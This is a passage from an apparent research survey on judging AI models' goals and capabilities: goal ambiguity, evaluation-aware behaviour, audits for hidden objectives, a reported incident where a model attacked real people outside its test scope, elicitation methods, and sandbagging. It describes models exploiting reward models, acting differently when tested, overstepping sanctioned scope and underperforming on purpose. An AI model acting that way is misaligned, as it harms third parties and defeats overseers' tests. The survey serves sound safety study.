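Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, avoids this problem by making assumptions about the planner. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the usual ones: the agent acts optimally, its way of behaving doesn't change over time, and it behaves the same whether or not someone is collecting data. Assuming that the agent chooses optimally rules out the second and third rows of the table. Each choice then narrows down the reward. An agent that skips a coin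 to finish a level ten seconds sooner must value the ten seconds more than the coin. Enough varied choices rule out many of the rival rewards. Some will always remain, such as the same reward with every number doubled, but doubling doesn't change what the agent does.

If we assume that agents act optimally, an agent that misses coins because it jumps badly would look like one whose goal isn't to collect them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a method by Everitt and colleagues that deals with this problem. The method first measures an agent's abilities in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. Capability tests therefore help to identify an agent's goals.

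Rajcic and Søgaard still doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or simply not to be hungry. An experimenter could swap the cheese for something else yellow, but there would always be a finer distinction to draw. This objection seems right philosophically but matters less in practice, because a developer only needs to distinguish goals that would lead to importantly different actions.

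### When feedback can't separate two goals

In the maze, training included at least a few levels where the goals led to different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers what follows if training includes no such cases. In one example, a model learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The developers want the model to report what is true as far as it can tell, but it might instead learn to report what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to the same answers as long as the engineer is right, and to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

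Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. This is goal-environment ambiguity. Their lemma combines it with two other premises:

1. The training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival.
2. The rival diverges substantially, which means that in some other situation every policy that is best for the rival does very badly by the intended goal.
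3. The training procedure is indifferent, in the sense that it may output any agent that performs optimally in the training situations.

Training may therefore produce an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the rival goal outside the training situations. Such an agent is optimal in every training situation, by the first premise, so an indifferent training procedure may output it. By the second premise, it will do badly in some situation outside training.

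By the lemma, even perfectly accurate feedback can't guarantee that the code reviewer is honest, so long as the engineer would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. Mistakes inside the training data make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 30 of 1,000 programs, all with the same kind of timing bug. A model that finds and reports every bug matches 970 of the engineer's verdicts, while a model that has learned to predict the engineer matches all 1,000. Training on these mistakes therefore rewards the wrong aim, although the same mistakes in a test's answer key can help reveal which aim a model has. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's training mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally on the feedback is a simulator of the evaluator.

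The third premise is the most open to dispute, because real training procedures aren't indifferent between models with equal loss, as the work on implicit bias found. A procedure might favour honest reporting because predicting the engineer requires a model of the engineer as well as a model of the code. It might instead favour the simulator if the engineer relies on a few crude signs that are easy to learn. The lemma contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show which is more common. It does show that anyone who expects good feedback to produce an honest model has to explain why training would favour that model over an equally successful alternative. The proof covers only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

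### When tests can't separate two goals

Santos-Grueiro makes a related argument about testing a finished model, called the Alignment Verifiability Problem. It also has three premises. First, an evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations. Second, models may behave differently in response to cues that they are being tested. Third, two hypotheses about the model's aims predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro concludes that no behavioural test confined to those situations can tell which hypothesis is true.

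The proof multiplies the probabilities of the evaluator's questions by the probabilities of the model's answers. Since both hypotheses give the same answers to the same questions, they give every possible test record the same probability, and no analysis of the record can favour one of them. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the third premise, that the two hypotheses agree on every test. (Proving that a capability is absent has formal limits of its own.) The proof leaves open the more interesting question of how often such pairs exist for real models. Santos-Grueiro shows that they can exist by fine-tuning a small Llama model to comply perfectly when its prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal is only implicit. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training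 has the same effect.

A second result is more useful to someone designing a test. Let $V$ be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any kind of action, and let $I$ be the information that the model's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in. If the model has no other clue, then

$$V \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but they appear half the time in deployment. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing will pass every test and take the shortcut half the time in deployment. If test and deployment are equally likely, the presence or absence of guardrails provides about 0.22 nats of information about which one the agent is in (a nat is a unit like the bit, based on natural logarithms). The bound on the difference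 between the agent's behavior in tests and in deployment is then 0.66, and the actual difference is 0.5. If the guardrails were missing in only 1% of deployment cases, the bound would fall to about 0.08.

So an evaluator who can't rule out every rival goal can still limit how much a rival goal could change behaviour by making the tests look like ordinary use. In practice, $I$ is hard to measure for a large language model, which may detect cues that no human has noticed.

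### Searching for a planted goal

Evaluators can use evidence other than behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The model had learned about flaws in the reward models that companies use to train assistants, and its objective was to exploit those flaws by giving answers that such a reward model would score highly, whether or not they helped the user.

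Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, searches of the training data, and a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

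The result is evidence against the view that hidden goals can't be discovered. It also weakly supports the arguments about behaviour, though one team's failure may reflect its luck or its choice of prompts. It is harder to tell how much the training data helped. The data included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, so a team could find the objective partly by reading about it. If a goal emerged by accident from ordinary training, the data might not describe it. The teams also knew that there was something to look for.

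### Reading a purpose from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights alone. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two synthetic tasks that involve sorting points into two groups. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in weights, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

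That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The paper acknowledges that the classifier may be at fault, and there is a specific reason to suspect this. Multiplying the weights of a linear network's layers together gives a single matrix that determines everything the network does. Many sets of raw weights give the same matrix, so a classifier could fail to spot the task even though a short calculation would reveal it. It is also hard to call sorting two clouds of points a goal, because these networks take no actions toward any outcome.

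Recent attempts to have language models read weights give mixed results. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude received the weights of networks trained to play four Atari games and a description of their inputs and outputs. Without running the networks, it identified three of the games. It worked out which actions the output layer separated and which parts of the game's memory had unusually large weights. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) reports that a model correctly read 528 of 540 moves in a repeated game from a network's weights, but was less reliable at naming the strategy those moves made up.

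*Mixed Signals* (2026), however, found that no model could identify the tasks that networks had been trained to perform on brain and heart recordings. The best score was 0.33, against 0.29 on control networks that had never learned any task. One model usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and then guessed the task that the dataset is best known for.

The successes show that weights can sometimes reveal what a network is for. But identifying a network as a Pong player is easier than finding out whether its goal is to score points or to keep the ball in play, and an auditor would need to know the goal.

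### Knowing that an act is harmful

A model's own answers are another possible source of evidence about its goals. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model was supposed to work within a simulated network, but it also took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

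During the most serious run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model had acceptable goals but falsely believed its targets weren't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run in a fully simulated environment. They stopped just before the harmful step and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it about the situation.

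With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it went ahead in every observed run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most cases, but it continued in 3 of 25. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though this finding depends somewhat on the question asked. When the question was only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

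A false belief therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, because the model could draw the right conclusion when asked. Testing its moral judgement with direct questions would have measured a capability and missed what the model does in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning. It gave bad arguments about the target more often than other models did, including less capable ones, and all the bad arguments they identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. In one, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that a project's owner was an AI. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Even with full access to the model's written reasoning, they could describe its behaviour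 much more confidently than the goal behind it.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind and recorded how often each one attempted the final harmful step, along with the main reason it gave when it held back:

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
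| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero may have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the act would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

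The newest Anthropic models' low scores could mean that they have better goals or that they are better at recognizing when they are in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say which, because these models considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

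## Eliciting latent capabilities, and telling elicitation from teaching

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people often posted questions that it had answered badly and concluded that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Gwern, who had set out the pretraining thesis, got good answers to many of these questions by rewriting the prompt or changing the sampling settings. Gwern's maxim was "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", since a model that has the knowledge can still fail when the prompt is bad.

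A success proves a capability only when luck is an unlikely explanation. A program that picks whole numbers from 1 to 20 at random has a 40% chance of answering 14 at least once in ten tries at six plus eight. Even when luck is ruled out, it can be hard to decide what a model knows. Suppose a model explains gravity by general relativity in 10% of samples and by Newton's theory in the rest. About three bits of evidence would bring general relativity up to even odds, so it seems fair to say that the model knows the theory. Another model might mention general relativity just as often but talk nonsense in 70% of samples. Most people would hesitate to say that this model understands gravity, even though the same three bits would bring general relativity up to even odds.

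Prompting could have hidden a great deal of GPT-3's ability, since GPT-3 did no better on most tasks than BERT-Large, a far smaller model that had been fine-tuned. GPT-3 usually had 10 to 100 solved examples in its prompt, while BERT-Large had only a few hundred to train on for some of the tests. nost compared GPT-3's scores to the IQ score of an alien who takes the test while drunk and playing eight games of chess.

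Nost's later correction relied on prompt tuning, in which an evaluator replaces words in the prompt with vectors trained on examples of the task. But nost knew of no prompt-tuning results for a model as large as GPT-3, so how much GPT-3 itself could do remained unknown.

### How evaluators elicit a capability

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest method. An evaluator writes several versions of the instructions, tries them on practice problems, and scores the best one on fresh problems. Sometimes a single word changes the score. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a base model with 4 billion parameters 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 10.0% in one attempt, and 13.2% when they forced every response to begin with "Alright". They had noticed that a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning always began this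 way. An evaluator without that version would have had little reason to try the word.

Worked examples help largely by showing the model which task the evaluator means, as janus's translation experiment suggested. More examples are usually better, but janus found that one example can be worse than none because it adds its own ambiguity. For example, a single solved problem about trains could illustrate either arithmetic or stories about trains.

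Step-by-step reasoning gives a language model more computation. The model does a fixed amount of processing per token, so if it has to give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can read both results back and only has to add them.

Repeated sampling can bring large gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 821 hard mathematics problems. It was right 10.2% of the time in a single attempt, but given 256 attempts it solved 69.1% of the problems at least once. A user benefits only if something can pick out the correct answer. That is often possible for software, where a program can run the tests, but much harder for an essay or a business plan.

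A scaffold lets the model act and see the results. The model writes a command, such as a search query, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there until it answers or runs out of turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The model has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality, so if it gets only one search per attempt, extra attempts won't make up for the missing second search. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, they found performance levelled off at two rounds.

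Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning on examples of the task changes the model's weights. Redwood Research contrasts it with prompting a "helpful-only" model, roughly one without the usual training to refuse. Developers find a helpful-only model convenient because they can test many capabilities with it, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each one. But fine-tuning tends to bring out more. In *The Elicitation Game*, it worked best at recovering abilities that researchers had hidden.

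### Was the capability there before?

Fine-tuning is also the hardest method to interpret. Suppose the company with the chemistry model fine-tunes it on 500 worked solutions, and its score rises from 55 to 80. The model may already have been able to do the chemistry and learned only what the company wanted, or it may have learned chemistry from the solutions. Both would produce the same increase in score.

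The difference matters for safety. If a model already has a dangerous capability, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model has to learn the capability, that person also needs the knowledge to teach it.

One way to tell elicitation from teaching is to limit how much the training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained only a few randomly chosen weights in a model and compared the result with fine-tuning the whole model. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

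If each weight is a 32-bit number, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about 70 words of plain text. A chemistry course wouldn't fit in that space, so if changing 100 weights makes a model much better at chemistry, most of the chemistry must already have been in the other weights. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 weights could in principle hold 40,000 bytes, the length of a long article. In practice, training uses much less of each weight's capacity.

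A comparison is also needed, because any model can easily learn some behaviours when only a few of its weights are trained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a baseline. The evaluator trains a random fraction of the model's weights for 100 steps, tests the model every 10 steps, and divides the model's score by its score when all the weights are trained for the same number of steps. The evaluator then repeats this on control models of similar size that probably don't have the behaviour. If the controls learn it just as easily, the original result isn't evidence that the behaviour was latent.

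### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the added information more directly. As a model works through its training examples, they record its loss on each one just before training on it. They then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

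Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model has trained on it, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The result, called excess description length, estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from its training data.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish with a loss of 0.5. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its total loss over training is $3 + 99 \times 0.5 = 52.5$ bits. The finished model would have a total loss of 50 bits on 100 fresh examples, so it has absorbed $52.5 - 50 = 2.5$ bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over the whole run and averages 1.75 bits, for a total of 175 bits, so it has absorbed $175 - 50 = 125$ bits. An evaluator who compared only the losses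 before and after training could not tell the two models apart.

One example can elicit so much because it may show the model which task to perform. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already give all three kinds of answer only needs to learn which one the evaluator wants. Teaching a new skill usually requires more examples, partly because the model has to see every component of the skill. If a skill has 20 components and each example shows one at random, it takes about 72 examples on average to see them all.

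If this is right, each additional example should add fewer bits than the one before in elicitation, while in teaching the bits per example may rise until the model has seen enough of the components to generalise. Donoway and colleagues report several experiments that fit this account. When they shuffled the labels at random, the measure fell to nearly zero, however much the model trained. In the most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation, so they knew the skill was there, and then fine-tuned the model on the target task. The information it needed for that task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

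*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML, extends these results to reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

The criterion separates a large body of knowledge from a hint about how to use it well, but it can't separate elicitation from teaching when the missing piece is itself small. For example, GPT-4 could usually decode a cipher with a shift of 1 but hardly ever one with a shift of 2. If a few examples fixed this, one evaluator could say the examples had elicited a general ability to decode ciphers, and another could say they had taught GPT-4 to count back two letters. The number of bits would be the same under both descriptions.

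Teaching can also appear to take few bits if it concerns only rare inputs. A new rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions adds only 0.05 bits per question on average. But a model learning an unfamiliar answer format may absorb many bits without learning anything about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The count also depends on the training procedure, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from given answers.

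It may be more useful for a safety evaluator to report how much data and training a capability required than to argue about whether the training elicited or taught it. Knowing that a model needed fifty examples and an hour of training is informative in either case.

### Counting solutions with pass@k

Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether training elicits a capability or teaches it. The model practises on its own attempts and nobody shows it a solution, so it may only get better at using what it has. However, game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero also learned from their own play, and they found strategies that nobody had given them. Yue and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing, whereas a language model has so many possible outputs that it would almost never find a correct one without pretraining to guide it.

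To tell whether training has made new problems solvable or only made old successes more frequent, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly per sample usually looks incapable on a single attempt. With 64 samples, its chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%$, and with 256 it is over 99%.

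Researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. For example, if one of four samples is correct, half of the six pairs include it, so the estimate for two attempts is 50%.

Lucky guesses inflate the score as $k$ grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would answer about 64% of them correctly. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a faulty argument can still end at the right number. Correct code is much harder to produce by luck, because it has to pass a whole set of tests.

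### The case that reinforcement learning reveals abilities

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts, $k$, increased, and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

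They also followed one model through a training run. These are its scores on the 821 problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Correct with 1 attempt | Correct with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but its coverage, the number of problems it could solve at all, fell by about 43. Most of that loss came after step 150, by which point the model had made most of its gain and lost only about 7 problems. Some other training algorithms left coverage slightly higher than the base model's, so the evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that it narrows it.

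Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 48%. But the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

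Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain their results. On the AIME, they removed 12 of 30 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. On an easier set of school problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Luck explains some successes but probably not the overall pattern, although the AIME check involves very few problems.

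They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation. It outperformed the base model at every value of $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities, which makes it more informative that it detected none after reinforcement learning.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample. The problems had seemed newly learned only because the base model was judged on one attempt at each. This is a reason not to rely on single attempts, but it doesn't show whether a base model can already solve problems that it fails thousands of times.

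Some of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from formatting. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, the grader accepted only answers in a particular format. A short period of reinforcement learning raised the share of answers in that format from 9% to 53%, and the score rose from 5% to 17.5%. The share of answers that were correct regardless of format changed much less. When the researchers instead strengthened the same internal features in the base model by hand, its score rose to 19.2%. They also cite work in which accuracy improved even with spurious rewards, which don't track correctness. Such rewards can hardly teach a model mathematics, so in those cases the ability must have come from earlier training.

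### How few choices does training change?

The experiment with "Alright" was part of a larger effort to find where the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side, using the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token and the base model's output everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain.

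The base model wrote 96% of each solution, but this is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model intervened roughly 250 times in each. A chess player who received advice on only the hardest moves would make most of the moves alone and still owe the win to the adviser. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%, so the base model needed better decisions as well as less randomness.

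They also tested the idea that reinforcement learning merely makes a model's likely responses even more likely. If so, doing this without training should work as well. Their method raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, this improved three base models by 2 to 4 percentage points but left them about 8 to 12 points behind their trained versions. On the AIME it brought no consistent gain. The result counts against the simplest version of the elicitation view, although the sampler had trouble with long solutions and often got stuck repeating text.

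### The case that it adds abilities

Reinforcement learning may need more time to produce new abilities. When Du and colleagues trained their model for another 2,000 steps, the share of problems it answered correctly, regardless of the wrapper, rose from 30% to 41%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also cite ProRL, a 2025 project which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But Du and colleagues' figures are averages over attempts, so the gain could still come from solutions that the base model would occasionally find.

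Zhai and colleagues argue that tasks with tools are different. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), which gives a model $k$ attempts with at most $T$ rounds of tool use in each. They trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 problems. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the models solved this many of 100 problems in each category:

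| Type of problem | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning made five problems solvable that weren't before, and one problem stopped being solvable. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on such tasks, but the numbers are too small to support that conclusion on their own. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training didn't include, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so changes of this size can happen by chance. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on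 each attempt will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is firmer. On the dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitating model did not, while the imitating model solved only one that the other did not. This suggests that practice on its own attempts preserved or built an ability that copying experts did not. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and improved how it combined the results. That sounds like elicitation of strategies, even if the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

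Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how both descriptions can apply to the same training. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$. Reinforcement learning on single steps might raise the rate per step to 70%, and the chance of solving the whole problem to $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$. The training has only strengthened existing skills, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

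They tested this with four algebraic systems designed not to appear in any pretraining text. They trained the models only on single operations, then gave them problems with two to five. The models' success rates on these problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills also got worse during training, which fits the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

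To decide what counts as new, Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model's chance of solving it per attempt is below about 2.3%, and as solvable if the chance is above 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts on average. The lower threshold is the highest chance consistent with zero successes in 128 attempts, at 95% confidence. On this definition, the five-step problem moves from out of reach to solvable. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so an evaluator who allowed that many would say the model had the ability all along.

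### Getting past problems that always fail

A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, they all get the same reward, so the model gets no signal about which to prefer. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group about 85% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore learns least from the problems that would extend what the model can do.

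Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a way around this. They first sample a model up to 256 times on each problem to find which ones it rarely or never solves. They pick 20 problems near the limit of its ability and briefly fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then train the model by reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limit each time.

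Across five models, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that a training programme that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning itself does this, because the teacher's solutions may have introduced new methods. However, there were only twenty solutions per cycle, so by the information criterion they might have elicited methods the models had already partly learned. Two of the three test sets also came from the AIME, where many attempts make a model more likely to reach a correct answer by luck.

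### What would reconcile the findings

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a "new" ability. On the elicitation view, an ability is old if the base model ever shows it in a feasible number of samples. The other side calls it new if the model goes from almost always failing to often succeeding. A five-step problem can meet both definitions, but longer tasks are harder to reconcile with the elicitation view. If a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need around 29 billion attempts on average to succeed once. If training raised that rate to 95% per step, the model would succeed 36% of the time. It would be odd to say that the base model could do the task all along, even though training had only improved the individual steps.

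The rest of the disagreement may come from the training conditions. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model trained on a fixed set of complete problems mostly learns to repeat its occasional successes. It can go further if it is also trained on easier problems that exercise the missing steps, or gets some outside help to reach its first success. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion while Wang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues did. It would also explain the results with tools, if those hold up in larger tests.

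A study could test this explanation by training copies of one base model on the same subject, some only on complete problems and others on a sequence that builds up to them. The test problems should need different numbers of steps and have answers that are hard to guess. The researchers would sample the base model thousands of times on each problem and compare its success rates with those of the trained copies. If the explanation is right, the sequence should help most on the problems with the most steps, including ones the base model never solves. The researchers should also give the base model good prompts. Yue and colleagues deliberately left out worked examples to keep the comparison even, so their base models may have been capable of more than they showed.

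The studies so far mostly use models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and at most a few thousand training steps. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more opportunities to build one skill on another.

An evaluator can still use repeated sampling as an early warning. If a model solves a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, more reinforcement learning may well make it reliable, and an evaluator who tries only once will probably miss it. But the warning can fail for tasks with many steps. If the model succeeds in 0.24% of attempts, there is a 73% chance that 128 samples contain no success, though training on the separate steps could soon raise the success rate to 17%. For such tasks, the evaluator should test the separate steps as well as the whole task.

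## Tests on models whose hidden capabilities are known

Better elicitation raised the chemistry model's score from 30 to 55, but nobody could tell whether 55 was close to its best. With any ordinary model, evaluators can compare the scores from different elicitation methods, but they can't tell how close those scores are to the model's true capability.

Researchers get around this with model organisms, models to which they deliberately give a known property. In this case, the property is a capability that the model shows only under a condition the researchers control, such as a password in the prompt. They know the model's score with the password, so they can work out how much of the hidden performance a method recovers without it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use the formula

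$$R = \frac{a_{\text{elicited}} - a_{\text{hidden}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. If a model scores 80 with the password and 30 without it, a method that reaches 55 has recovered half of what was hidden. For the ordinary chemistry model, the numerator is also 25, but nobody knows the denominator.

### What counts as sandbagging

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation, which either the developer or the model itself may cause. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

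A wrong answer to a chemistry problem can look the same whatever caused it, so an evaluator has to vary the conditions to find the cause. A model that lacks the skill will fail under every prompt. A model that refuses usually does so openly, so the evaluator can count its refusals separately. A base model that is continuing a weak student's worksheet will answer badly whether or not anyone is testing it. A sandbagging model solves the problem in other settings but fails it on the kind of test it has some reason to fail.

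These categories overlap, because a model can sandbag by imitating a weaker one. Evaluators also need to know what the model can do before they can call a low score sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore uses only harmless questions that the same model has already answered correctly, and tests whether the model fails them when it believes they measure a dangerous capability.

Most model organisms sandbag only in a loose sense, because researchers train them to do badly under a fixed condition. The models can do this without any strategy.

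### Password-locked models

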